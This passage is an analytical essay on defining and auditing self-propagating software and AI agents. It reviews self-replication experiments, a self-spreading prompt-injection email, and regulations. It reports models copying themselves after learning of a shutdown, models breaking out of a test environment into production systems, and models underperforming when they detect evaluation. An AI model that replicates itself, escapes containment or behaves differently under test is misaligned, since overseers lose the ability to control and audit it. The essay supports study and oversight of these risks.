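4. The computer checks that the proof establishes exactly this statement, and runs the program only if it does.

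A computer can check a proof mechanically, though finding one may take ingenuity, because each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed list of rules. The recipient therefore doesn't have to trust the author. If someone alters the program on the way, the recipient's computer rejects it unless the proof still proves the altered version safe.

Another way to provide the evidence is to write the program in a restricted language. If a language has no instruction for changing files, its programs can't infect any. If the number of repetitions of every loop must be fixed before the loop starts, every program stops. Linux similarly restricts eBPF programs, which are small programs that users can load into the core of the operating system. It analyses each program first and rejects it unless the analysis shows that it will end and use only the memory it is allowed to.

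Undecidability still has an effect, but it now causes harmless programs to be among those refused. Suppose that a gatekeeper, A, always answers "accept" or "refuse" and never accepts a program that can infect others. Consider this variant of Cohen's contradictory virus:

```
refused:
    if A(text of refused) = accept:
        infect another program
    else:
        stop
```

If a gatekeeper A never accepts a virus, it must reject a program written to infect others when A accepts it and to stop when A rejects it. Because A rejects this program, the program always stops without infecting anything. Every gatekeeper that never accepts a virus therefore rejects at least one harmless program.

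Proof-carrying code has the same limitation. In any given system of sound rules, some harmless programs have no proof that they are harmless, so even unlimited time to search would not help. An algorithm can list every valid proof by generating all possible texts and checking each one. If every program that never copies itself had a proof of this, the algorithm would eventually find it. Another algorithm can eventually confirm every program that does copy itself exactly. Running both would therefore decide whether any given program copies itself, which is impossible.

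Languages that guarantee stopping also leave something out. Suppose that an algorithm can list all the programs in such a language that take and return a number, as P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on. The function

$$f(n) = P_n(n) + 1$$

always gives an answer, because every program in the list stops. But it differs from P₀ on input 0, from P₁ on input 1, and so on, so no program in the language computes it. In particular, the language can't express an interpreter for all its own programs. This is a mathematical version of the price that Cohen put on giving up general interpretation.

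These losses may matter little in practice, since nobody needs the program `refused`. The main burden is writing programs in a form that a machine can check. An author who knows why a program is safe can often rewrite it in an acceptable form or add the missing steps of the proof, whereas a detector has to work without the author's help.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the stated property. A program proved never to write outside its own memory may still email copies of itself, unless the property rules that out too. Stating the right property can be harder than checking it. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements in web pages. The same code could be malware, an ad blocker that the computer's owner wants, or something the owner has knowingly accepted in return for another benefit.

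The proof also depends on a model of the computer. If the processor, the operating system or the proof checker doesn't work as described, a correct proof can be irrelevant. Emulators have a similar weakness. Nachenberg pointed out that a simulated 80486 processor might not correctly run a program written for the older 80286, and that simulating every type of processor would mean running each file about 20 times.

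Even isolation rests on assumptions about how information travels. Cohen deliberately ignored hidden paths for information in his analysis, including the path through the user. Two unconnected computers are isolated in his model, but a person can carry a virus from one to the other on a memory stick.

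## What counts as self-propagation when the program is an AI system?

An ordinary virus is a single text, so it is clear what it has to copy. An AI agent built on a language model has several parts. The *weights* are the trained numbers that make up the model, and they can fill more than a hundred gigabytes. The *scaffold* is ordinary software that runs the model, carries out its commands and stores its notes. The *prompt* is the text that gives the agent its task. These parts may be on different computers, and people can replace one without changing the others.

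### Which part is the program?

Let I be the software that runs a model. It takes the weights w and some text t, and returns the model's output. The routine S from the proof of the recursion theorem can build the weights into the software in advance:

$$\varphi_I(w, t) = \varphi_{S(I,w)}(t).$$

On the left, I is the interpreter and the weights are part of its input. On the right, the software and the weights together form the interpreter, and only the text t is the program. Both sides describe the same computation. Since a string is a virus only relative to an interpreter, one first has to choose where the program ends and the interpreter begins.

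| Program | Interpreter | What a copy must contain |
|---|---|---|
| weights, scaffold and prompt | a computer with standard software | all three |
| scaffold and prompt | a computer connected to a model that runs elsewhere | the scaffold and prompt |
| prompt | a running model with its scaffold | only the text |

The second row describes an agent whose scaffold sends text over the internet to a model on a company's servers. The agent propagates in Cohen's formal sense if it copies its scaffold and prompt to another machine, and the copy uses the same servers and copies itself in turn. The agent doesn't copy the model it relies on, just as a virus doesn't copy the operating system it relies on.

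In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) count an AI system as self-replicating only if it creates a "running, separated copy" that has the same functionality and keeps working if the original stops. They mostly tested models that anyone can download, because an agent built on OpenAI's o1 and all its copies would stop as soon as OpenAI switched off the server. Their condition is about how hard the copies are to stop, whereas Cohen requires only that copying continues.

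Some systems fall between the two. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built an experimental worm controlled by a language model, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). Copies on machines without a graphics processor (GPU) can't run the model, so they send their reasoning tasks to copies on machines that have one. If one GPU machine fails, the others take over its work. Many of the copies can't work alone, but the worm as a whole needs no outside model.

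Whether an AI system counts as self-propagating also depends on whether its prompt is treated as input or as part of the program. Cohen's virus is a program that *can* infect others, meaning that it does so on at least one input. A capable agent with command-line access can copy its own files if asked. If the request is an input, every such agent can propagate, and so can any file-copying tool. If the request is part of the program, only agents that already contain it qualify, and a copy is complete only if it also contains the request. The second reading is more useful because it separates an agent that is set up to spread from one that is only able to. It isn't always easy to apply, since training can also give a model lasting tendencies, which would be copied with the weights and need no prompt.

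### Text that makes a model pass it on

In the third row of the table, only text spreads. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated a prompt that spreads between applications built on language models, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

Suppose that many people use an assistant that looks up old emails when it drafts a reply. One email contains a text t that leads the model to include t in whatever it writes. When the assistant later looks up that email, its draft contains t, and the recipient's assistant stores the draft in turn. If m is the model, and a and b are the texts that the application places around t, then t replicates when

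$$m(a\,t\,b) = c\,t\,d$$

for some texts c and d, and the application delivers this output to a place where a model will read it. The weights stay where they are and do not change. A chain letter that promises luck to anyone who copies it works in much the same way, with human readers as the interpreter.

The same email is harmless in a program that only displays it. It may also stop replicating when the assistant's maker updates the model, even if the email is unchanged. The recursion theorem does not guarantee that a given model has any self-replicating prompt, because the theorem applies to programming languages that can express every computation, whereas a model may not follow the instructions in a text.

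Models usually choose their words partly at random, so t may replicate on one occasion and not on the next. Cohen's formal definition is too strict here because it requires a successor in every run. The average number of new copies each copy produces is a more useful measure. If each message reaches k assistants and each passes t on with probability p, this average is kp. With k = 5 and p = 0.3, it is 1.5, and one copy becomes about 58 after ten generations. If a defence lowers p to 0.1, the average falls to 0.5 and the text dies out, so a defence can stop the spread even if it only makes copying less likely.

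### When is an altered copy still a copy?

People routinely alter AI models in ways that leave the result recognisably related to the original. *Quantisation* compresses a model by storing its numbers, called parameters, less precisely. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the largest model that Air and colleagues used, has 122 billion parameters, which would take about 244 gigabytes at two bytes each. Their agents copied a version that took about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per parameter. *Fine-tuning* trains a model further and changes some of its parameters. *Distillation* trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an old one, and the two may have no parameters in common.

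Cohen's phrase "possibly evolved" does not limit how much a copy may differ from the original, so all three kinds of copy can qualify if the system makes them itself and they can propagate in turn. The requirement that copies can propagate matters most for distillation. If each generation distils itself into a slightly weaker model and the line eventually dies out, no generation meets Cohen's formal definition, even if the line has spread to a million machines.

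Pan and colleagues' condition of "same functionality" is stricter, since even light compression changes some of a model's answers. It is also harder to check, because no algorithm can determine in general whether two different programs are equivalent.

Experiments so far have also produced altered copies whose weights stay the same while other parts change. In one of Anthropic's tests, small models left notes for later copies of themselves. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. The Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code after failed attempts, although nobody had instructed it to improve itself. Comparing only the weights would miss both the notes and the rewritten code.

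An agent may also download a copy instead of copying the files it already has. In most of Air and colleagues' successful runs, the agent transferred the weights from the machine it was working on. In a smaller share, it downloaded the same file from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, which nobody had suggested. A definition that requires a program to supply its own text would exclude the download, because the agent supplies only the name of the model. Removing the public file would prevent the download but not the transfer.

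### How experiments have scored replication

Pan and colleagues combined 32 models with one scaffold and asked each system to replicate itself in a second container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer. Each system was given the login details and had to transfer its files, install missing software, and start both the model and the scaffold. A trial succeeded if both were running in the new container and responded to a tester's greeting. Eleven systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two succeeded seven times. With so few trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for seven successes runs from about 40 to 89 per cent. The greeting is also a much weaker test than the definition, because a different model in the same scaffold would have answered it too.

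*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, tests the necessary skills separately. As Air and colleagues describe it, the tasks cover obtaining resources, extracting weights, installing them on other computers and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of 20 families of tasks, where a task counted as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. Success on separate tasks doesn't imply a similar success rate for the whole process. If a process has ten independent steps and each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the whole process succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time.

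The benchmark *SOCK* (2025) has the broadest definition. It counts copying a local file as self-replication, though at a lower level than copying to another machine. Eight models completed 26 of 40 model-task combinations.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research were the first to require that the agent also gain control of the target machine. Four of the eight milestones they track concern gaining control, and the other four are finding the weights, transferring them, starting the model and getting an answer from it. An attempt counts as a success once the new copy answers, whether or not that copy could spread further. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts (33 per cent) and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 9 of 47 (19 per cent). These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 times, so it succeeded in 7 per cent of all its runs.

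The researchers tested further spread separately. In most of these runs, they saved a finished copy and launched it against the next target themselves. In a stricter version, each copy had to launch the next one, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs. They also gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes, it had spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, with no further human action. This is the clearest case of self-propagation in the study, because the weights, scaffold and prompt were all transferred and each copy started the next. This single demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

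Guan and colleagues measured how the worm spread through a whole network. In each of 15 trials, they started it on one machine and let it spread without human help. It took about five days to reach half the network, which is slow for a worm, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman reported Anthropic's experiments with smaller devices. They simulated a network of eight devices on cloud computers, placed a worm on one device, and gave it the task of setting up a working model on each. Of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report. Models with 30 billion parameters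 or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

| Experiment | What counted as success | Must the copy spread further? | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | model and scaffold run elsewhere and respond | no | 7 of 10 trials |
| *RepliBench* | separate tasks | no | above 50 per cent on 15 of 20 task families |
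| Air and colleagues, single copy of own weights | new model answers a query | no | 16 of 48 runs |
| Air and colleagues, self-driven chain | each copy launches the next | yes | 2 of 32 runs, and one chain of three copies |
| Guan and colleagues | an independent agent runs on the new machine | yes, to reach later generations | half the network in about five days |
| Zhou and Freeman | a working model on each machine | part of the task | all 8 machines in 4 of 5 trials |

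The percentages in the last column don't form a single scale, since each row measures a different achievement.

The number of machines a worm infects can differ from the number of copies it makes, as another of Anthropic's tests shows. The researchers split Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they ran it at 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. A worm that split its model this way would have to take over 15 boxes to gain one copy, and losing one box could disable that copy unless another box held the same part of the model.

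### Objections to the experiments

Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, raised three objections to Anthropic's study: the instructions explicitly told the programs to spread, the target machines required no login, and the researchers' own testing software launched the programs. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) likewise describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed.

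Being instructed to spread doesn't affect whether a system counts as self-propagating. Every conventional worm contains such an instruction, written by its author, and still counts. The criterion is whether the instruction travels with the copy. The objection is stronger against the claim that AI systems will copy themselves on their own initiative, which these experiments did not test. Air and colleagues distinguish *capability*, whether a system can replicate if it tries, from *propensity*, whether it tries, and measured only capability. The evidence on propensity is mixed. Pan and colleagues observed cases in which a system working on an unrelated task learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself without explicit instructions. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations up to late 2025.

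Open access limits what the results imply about real networks. The Palisade study's results are similarly limited, because each target had one easily exploited weakness and no other defences. The agents also received each target's address, whereas a worm in the wild would have to find machines that were both vulnerable and powerful enough to run it. Air and colleagues consider finding such machines the most likely bottleneck. Their public simulator, which produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, assumes an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* notes that the researchers present the simulator's results as an upper limit. Guan and colleagues' network also had no active defences, and every machine in it had at least one weakness.

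Kurtzer's point about the testing software is the most relevant to the definition. If a researcher's program has to start each new copy, the AI system has produced a runnable copy but has not completed the cycle. The same is true of the Palisade runs in which researchers launched the saved copies, but not of the chain from Canada to India, where each agent launched the next.

Other critics question whether any of this is new. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School calls the Palisade system "a worm with a planner attached". The label is accurate, since the system copies itself from machine to machine and needs no host program. Calling it a worm also means accepting that it propagates itself. Jeff Watkins, a consultant quoted in the same article, adds that a full language model is far harder to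 move than a small worm. That is a good reason to expect slow spread through well-monitored networks, though it applies less to the small models in Anthropic's tests.

### Claude installs Qwen

Palisade's best-known number is 81 per cent, the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6. The model refused 4 of 40 runs and succeeded in 29 of the other 36. But Claude runs on company servers and can't transfer its own weights, so the researchers had it install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The paper prints two of the prompts in full, and they asked for different things:

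| Part of the original agent | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's weights | replaced by Qwen's | replaced by Qwen's |
| its scaffold | copied and adjusted to use Qwen | replaced by another scaffold, Codex CLI |
| its task | not passed on | not passed on |

Under the second prompt, no part of the agent that did the installation ended up on the target machine. Let O be the Opus agent with its task, and let Q be the system it installed. Has O propagated itself?

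*Cohen's definition in words* requires a possibly evolved copy of the original. Cohen allowed any amount of change, but Q is not a modified version of O. Q's weights were already on the first machine and would have been the same whichever model had installed them, so O is an installer of Q. Under the first prompt, one could say that only the scaffold was copied, with the model as part of its interpreter. The scaffold would then be self-propagating only in the sense that any file is when somebody tells an agent to copy it.

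Every member of a *viral set* must have a successor in the set, but the successor need not resemble it. The set {O, Q} fails because Q has no task, so it answers queries and installs nothing. Suppose O had also passed on an instruction to install the same system on the next machine, producing Q\* instead of Q, and assume for simplicity that every attempt succeeds. Then O produces Q\* and Q\* produces Q\*, so {O, Q\*} is a viral set. O would count as a virus that evolves into Q\*, much as 0 evolves into 1 on machine A. Under this definition, {O, Q} fails because Q lacks the instruction, and the change of weights makes no difference.

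Adleman's definition concerns a function that infects host programs, and O has no host. O also adds new software to a machine, which the definition doesn't allow for because it fixes the number of programs. One can make the case fit by letting A(p) be a program that discards its host p and then does what O did, with the installed files treated as data. A(p) then gives the same result whatever p is, so A always injures. It never infects, because Q is not an infected form of any program. A is therefore an Epeian virus, and it doesn't propagate.

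*The propagation-function definition* depends on the choice of B. If B(v, p) = S(v, p), every program is a virus, including O, so the definition doesn't distinguish viruses from other programs. A more informative choice is to let B(O, p) be Q, the system that O left on the target. The definition then requires O and Q to produce the same result when run. They don't, because O installs a model and Q waits for a query. If O also passed on the instruction, both would install the same system, and the equation could hold provided that they acted on the same machines and always succeeded.

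So O did not propagate itself under any of these definitions, unless one chooses B so that every program qualifies. The 81 per cent figure measures how well Claude can take over a weakly defended machine and set up a working AI system there. Air and colleagues use it to estimate what open-weight models will achieve as they catch up with Claude, which is reasonable because such a model would have access to its own weights. The figure provides little evidence about whether Claude could spread, since Claude would first have to obtain its weights from Anthropic's servers.

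Researchers often test whether a model can copy another model's weights instead of its own. Pan and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had tested their models by having them install Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and that the evaluation organisation METR had used another, GPT-J. In Anthropic's network test, according to 华尔街见闻, GLM-5.2 was spreading a far smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. It is therefore unclear whether the four successes in five trials count as self-propagation, as it is for Claude's 81 per cent.

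### Backups, load balancing and sub-agents

Companies copy AI systems all the time, and a useful definition should not count every copy as self-propagation.

| Operation | What is duplicated | What starts the copying | Can the copy make more copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | stored weights, scaffold and notes | a backup program | not until somebody restores and runs it |
| Load balancing | the running model | a control program | no, only the control program can |
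| Starting a sub-agent | a running agent, with a new prompt | the agent | if the scaffold allows it |
| Qwen chain from Canada to India | weights, scaffold and prompt | the agent | yes |

Cohen's formal definition wrongly counts backed-up programs as viruses. Suppose a computer backs up every program after running it. Whichever program v it runs, another copy of v later appears elsewhere, so {v} is a viral set for that computer. Even a calculator would be a virus, because the definition requires only that a copy appear after the program runs, regardless of what caused it.

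The missing condition is that the program must cause its own copying. One test is to replace it with a program that does nothing and check whether the machine copies the replacement too. A backup program would copy the replacement, so the original program did not cause the copying in that case. In the Qwen chain, a program that did nothing would have stayed in Canada, which suggests that the original program did cause the copying.

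Load balancing is a less clear case. A large service spreads its users' requests over several copies of a model, and a control program starts more copies when demand rises. A more useful model attracts more requests, so its usefulness helps cause it to be copied, but the same is true of any popular software. It seems better to require that the system itself supply the copy or give the order to make it. This would include an agent that used the control program to start more copies of its own model, but not a model that is merely in demand. An agent that deliberately sent requests to its own service until the control program added copies would remain a borderline case, because it would cause the copying without ordering it.

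Agents also start sub-agents to divide up a large task or begin part of it with an empty memory. In Palisade's tests of open-weight models, the first agent started a sub-agent on its own machine, and the sub-agent then installed the copy on the target. The researchers counted only that copy as a replica. Pan and colleagues' condition supports this choice, because a sub-agent that shares a model server with the original stops when that server stops.

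Cohen's formal definition has no such condition. A sub-agent is a new running system with an altered prompt, and the agent itself gives the order to start it. If every agent starts a sub-agent, without limit, the agents form a viral set. If the scaffold allows only three levels, agents at the last level cannot start sub-agents, so none of the agents is a virus. The same model can therefore count as a virus or not, depending on one setting in its scaffold.

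## What can a rule or an auditor decide about self-propagating AI?

Some proposed rules on self-propagating AI concern whether a system has copied itself, and others concern whether it could or ever will. Records can show that a system has copied itself, and one successful test can show that it is able to. Showing that it never will requires a proof, which nobody knows how to produce for large AI models.

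### What the rules say

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed a list of "red lines" for AI in Beijing, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Under the red line on replication in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), AI systems must not "be able to" copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. Copying includes making exact copies and creating new systems of "similar or greater abilities".

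The words "be able to" make this a limit on what a system can do, whether or not it ever does it. The statement also requires approval *and* assistance, so a system that copies itself on request but without help breaks the rule. On that reading, all eleven systems that replicated in the experiments of Pan and colleagues had broken it by March 2025. On a looser reading that treats the researchers' request as sufficient approval, none of them had. The phrase "similar or greater abilities" is also open to interpretation. Claude Opus 4.6 may not have broken the rule, because the model it installed on other machines, Qwen, was weaker than itself.

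The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats replication as a risk to assess and does not forbid it. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page, the safety and security chapter matters only to the few providers of the most advanced models. That chapter, in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), lists "capabilities to self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment" among the possible sources of systemic risk. It also names self-replication as a possible cause of people losing control of a model, but its glossary does not define the word.

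The glossary defines self-exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. A company that signs the code must report such a breach within five days of learning, or having good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. Moving the weights counts as self-exfiltration even if no one runs them. But an agent that copies only its scaffold and prompt, and keeps using the company's servers, may not have exfiltrated anything, depending on what counts as an "associated asset". An open-weight model has no secure storage to leave, because anyone can download its files.

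Company frameworks use similar language. A *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) on the website of the evaluation organisation METR repeats the code's description of loss of control. Pan and colleagues quote an earlier OpenAI framework that listed "self-replication with minimal human instruction" as a critical risk. An auditor applying that phrase has to decide how much instruction counts as minimal, since testing a system with a one-line request is very different from testing it with a page of steps.

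American bills of 2026 mostly address self-propagating AI without naming it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, defines a "critical safety incident" to include unauthorised exfiltration of weights and "loss of control", but does not define the second phrase. Stan's *Civilizational extinction risk* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. The earlier Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, however, mentions self-replication explicitly. Introduced in the U.S. Senate, it would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems and then recommend permanent oversight. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the recommendation would have to analyse any "self-replication capabilities" observed.

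Restating these texts as yes-or-no questions shows how differently an auditor would have to treat them.

| Text | Question | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS red line | Is there any situation in which the system copies itself without human approval and help? | one such copy proves a breach; failed attempts never prove compliance |
| EU code, sources of risk | Can the model replicate itself? | one success proves that it can |
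| EU code, incident reports | Did the model or an intruder access or move the weights? | complete records of access and transfer |
| OpenAI's earlier framework | Can the model replicate itself with minimal instruction? | one success, once someone has defined "minimal" |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Did anyone exfiltrate the weights, or lose control of the model? | records for the weights; a definition of "control" as well for the rest |
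| Senate bill of 2025 | Did the tests show any ability to replicate? | the test records |

### Did it, can it, will it ever?

An auditor with complete records can decide whether a system copied itself during a particular period, because the run is finite. One logged transfer is enough to prove copying even if the records are incomplete, but any gap might hide another transfer. The records must also be stored where the system cannot alter them.

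The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill of July 2026, would require companies to preserve such evidence, including model weights and telemetry (automatic measurements from the running system), according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. An auditor could not reconstruct what an agent did from the weights alone, because the agent chooses its words partly at random and reacts to replies from websites and other programs. The auditor would also need the agent's input and output text.

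The same bill's definition of an incident could exclude a real copy. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that the definition leaves out anything that occurs during "red-teaming or other structured testing". In the same week, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. An identical event would apparently not trigger the bill's emergency powers. It would make more sense to exclude only copies that stay inside the test environment, because a copy that got out would be as hard to remove as any other.

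Whether a system *can* copy itself is harder, because only a yes is provable by testing. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, 21 of the 32 systems failed all ten trials. If a system succeeds with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting

$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05$$

gives p ≈ 0.26. So a system that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail ten trials in a row more than 5 per cent of the time. After 300 failures the corresponding figure is about 1 per cent, which would still mean some 10,000 successes in a million attempts.

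Even that limit applies only to the same task with the same tools. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on component tasks and concluded that the models posed minimal risk of self-replication. Pan and colleagues then got models that ranked well below OpenAI's and Google's on public scoreboards to replicate themselves fully. Their scaffold prompted the model to note what was missing, what it had learned and what its next three steps would be. The companies had not published enough about their own scaffolds to show whether the scaffolding explains the different results, but the episode is a good reason to distrust a negative result from a single set-up.

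The EU code sets testing conditions meant to make negative results more informative. Evaluators must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a relevant attacker could, and give it tools like those it will have in use. The code suggests at least 20 business days of evaluation for most risks. If a model doesn't show an ability under these conditions, that is better evidence that it lacks the ability than the same result from a weaker test, but it isn't proof.

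In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose to ban systems that have certain capabilities or "can easily be modified to exhibit" them. Their summary does not mention replication, but a rule on replication could borrow the phrase. The auditor would then have to consider every easy modification as well as every input. Finding one easy modification that makes the system replicate would prove a violation, but failed attempts would leave other modifications untested.

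A promise that a system will never copy itself covers all inputs and all future times. No algorithm can check such a promise for every program. For a finite system the check is possible in principle, but there are far too many inputs to check in practice. If a model's vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, the number of different inputs of 100 tokens has 518 digits.

### When do the theorems apply to AI?

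A typical language model produces each token in a single pass, a fixed sequence of calculations on its weights and the text so far. The sequence never jumps back to an earlier step, so every pass ends and the halting problem does not arise. The model also accepts only a limited amount of text, so it has finitely many possible inputs. Every yes-or-no question about its single passes is therefore decidable.

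Deciding such a question can still be very hard. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete. Each unit in such a network passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Once we know which units are passing numbers on, we can calculate the output from the input with a linear formula. But the aircraft collision-avoidance networks on which they tested their method have 300 units each, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units to consider.

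An agent runs its model repeatedly, using a scaffold that feeds each output back to the model, stores notes and retrieves them later. Dale Schuurmans showed in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023) that this is enough for universal computation. He connected a Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory of unlimited size without changing the model's weights. The memory served as the tape of a small universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. At each step, a simple program gave the model the right instructions and the current symbol. The model's reply specified what to write, where to move and which state came next, and the program stored the result. There are only 30 combinations of state and symbol, so Schuurmans could check the model's replies in every relevant case.

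Suppose an agent of this kind has permission to copy itself and reliably follows this instruction: "Carry out program P step by step in your notes, and when P stops, copy yourself to the next machine." The agent copies itself if and only if P stops, so no algorithm can predict for every P whether it will copy itself, even though the weights stay the same and only the prompt changes.

The result depends much more on the loop and the memory than on the model, which acts as a table with 30 entries. An agent with command-line access becomes universal more directly, because it can write and run ordinary programs. Undecidability thus applies to AI agents for the same reason that it applies to laptops, and with the same limits. A real agent has finite storage and sometimes makes mistakes, and Schuurmans's construction avoids randomness by having the model always choose its most likely reply.

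### Undecidability arguments about AI safety

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues made the best-known argument of this kind in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They prove that no algorithm can always decide whether a program will harm people. They use the same reduction from the halting problem that Evans uses for viruses, but replace "infect another program" with "harm humans".

The proof is sound, but the title overstates the theorem. A guard can contain every program by refusing to run any. The theorem rules out a guard that always reaches a verdict, stops every harmful program and allows every harmless one. The proof also uses no property of superintelligence except the ability to run any program.

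An auditor has to judge one system, with known weights, tools and instructions, rather than all possible programs. No theorem shows that this particular system is hard to judge, so undecidability alone does not excuse a failure to audit it. But the auditor still needs a method. The immediate obstacle for today's large models is that nobody understands their weights well enough to prove much about their behaviour, which would be true even if the halting problem were decidable.

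In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues use Rice's theorem to argue that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its designers intend. Developers do not have to build arbitrary systems, so Melo and colleagues propose assembling systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, and guaranteeing that each system eventually stops.

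Developers can best respond to the undecidability results by building only systems they can check, but checking each operation separately does not rule out self-propagation. Reading a file is harmless on its own, and so is sending data to another machine, but an agent that can do both can send its own weights. The developer must therefore also prove that combinations of operations are safe.

Even when a program is guaranteed to stop on every input, no algorithm can decide in general whether some input will make it copy itself. Given any program N that copies nothing, a program v can receive a number n, run N for up to n steps, copy itself if N has stopped by then, and otherwise do nothing. This v always stops, but it copies itself on some input exactly when N stops, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary N stops. An auditor can still learn what v does on one given input by running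 it in isolation until it stops. To cover all inputs, the designer must also limit their number or build the system so that a proof is possible.

### A model that behaves differently in tests

Developers and government testers have found that recent models often recognise, or at least suspect, that they are being tested. Such a model might copy itself in real use but never during an audit, so the audit would give a wrong answer because the model's behaviour depends on being examined. Cohen's contradictory virus similarly makes a detector wrong by running the detector on its own text and doing the opposite of what the detector predicts.

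A model that suspects a test differs from Cohen's program, which contains the detector and is built to contradict its verdict. The model has no access to the auditor's verdict and reacts to clues, such as an artificial task or a machine with no real users. These clues can mislead it, and an auditor can remove them or study records from real use, where there is no test to recognise. Changing Cohen's detector, by contrast, only produces a new detector, for which another contradictory virus can be written.

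Cohen's argument covers every detector that always gives an answer, including one that only reads the program's text, whereas test-dependent behaviour directly affects only audits that watch what a model does. An auditor who could work out a model's behaviour from its weights would not need to run it, so it would not matter if the model behaved differently under test. Methods for doing this are still limited, so auditors depend on behavioural tests.

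Even partial recognition of tests makes self-copying harder to detect. Suppose a model recognises 95 per cent of tests, never copies itself in those, and copies itself in 20 per cent of the situations it takes to be real. It will then copy itself in 5 per cent × 20 per cent = 1 per cent of tests. An auditor would need about 300 independent tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it copy itself at least once, although the rate in real use might be one in five. If the model recognised every test, more tests of the same kind would not help, because a dangerous model and a harmless one would produce identical results.

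Rules have begun to address this. The EU code's definition of deception includes a model's "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing", and evaluators must use methods that minimise the risk. IDAIS has a separate red line against systems that can consistently mislead designers or regulators about whether they can cross the other red lines or are likely to. This red line is unusually hard to enforce by testing, because a system that successfully misleads its testers will pass. The FRONTIER Act's July text covers deception that subverts a developer's controls or monitoring, but excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit it. An auditor who catches a model deceiving in such an evaluation has therefore not found an "incident", even though the finding is important.

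### How much does an alarm tell an auditor?

Even a very accurate audit can produce mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose that one AI system in 10,000 replicates itself without permission. An audit detects 99 per cent of those systems and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. With these invented figures, auditing a million systems gives the following results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
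|---|---|---|---|
| Replicates | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Does not replicate | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0098,$$

or about 1 per cent. A rule that shut down every flagged system would shut down about a hundred harmless ones for each that replicates. The audit is still useful. It reduces the systems that need a closer look from a million to about 10,000, and among those that pass, only about one in a million replicates.

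A second audit with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged systems, would leave about 98 correct alarms and 100 false ones if the two audits' errors were independent. They may not be, since a harmless backup agent that moves large files at night could easily set off both.

The result also depends on what the audit tests for. The *ability* to replicate may be common. In a population like Pan and colleagues' sample, where 11 of 32 systems could replicate, 98 per cent of the same audit's alarms for this ability would be correct. But most of these systems might never replicate unless someone asked them to, so such an alarm is weak evidence that a system is already spreading.

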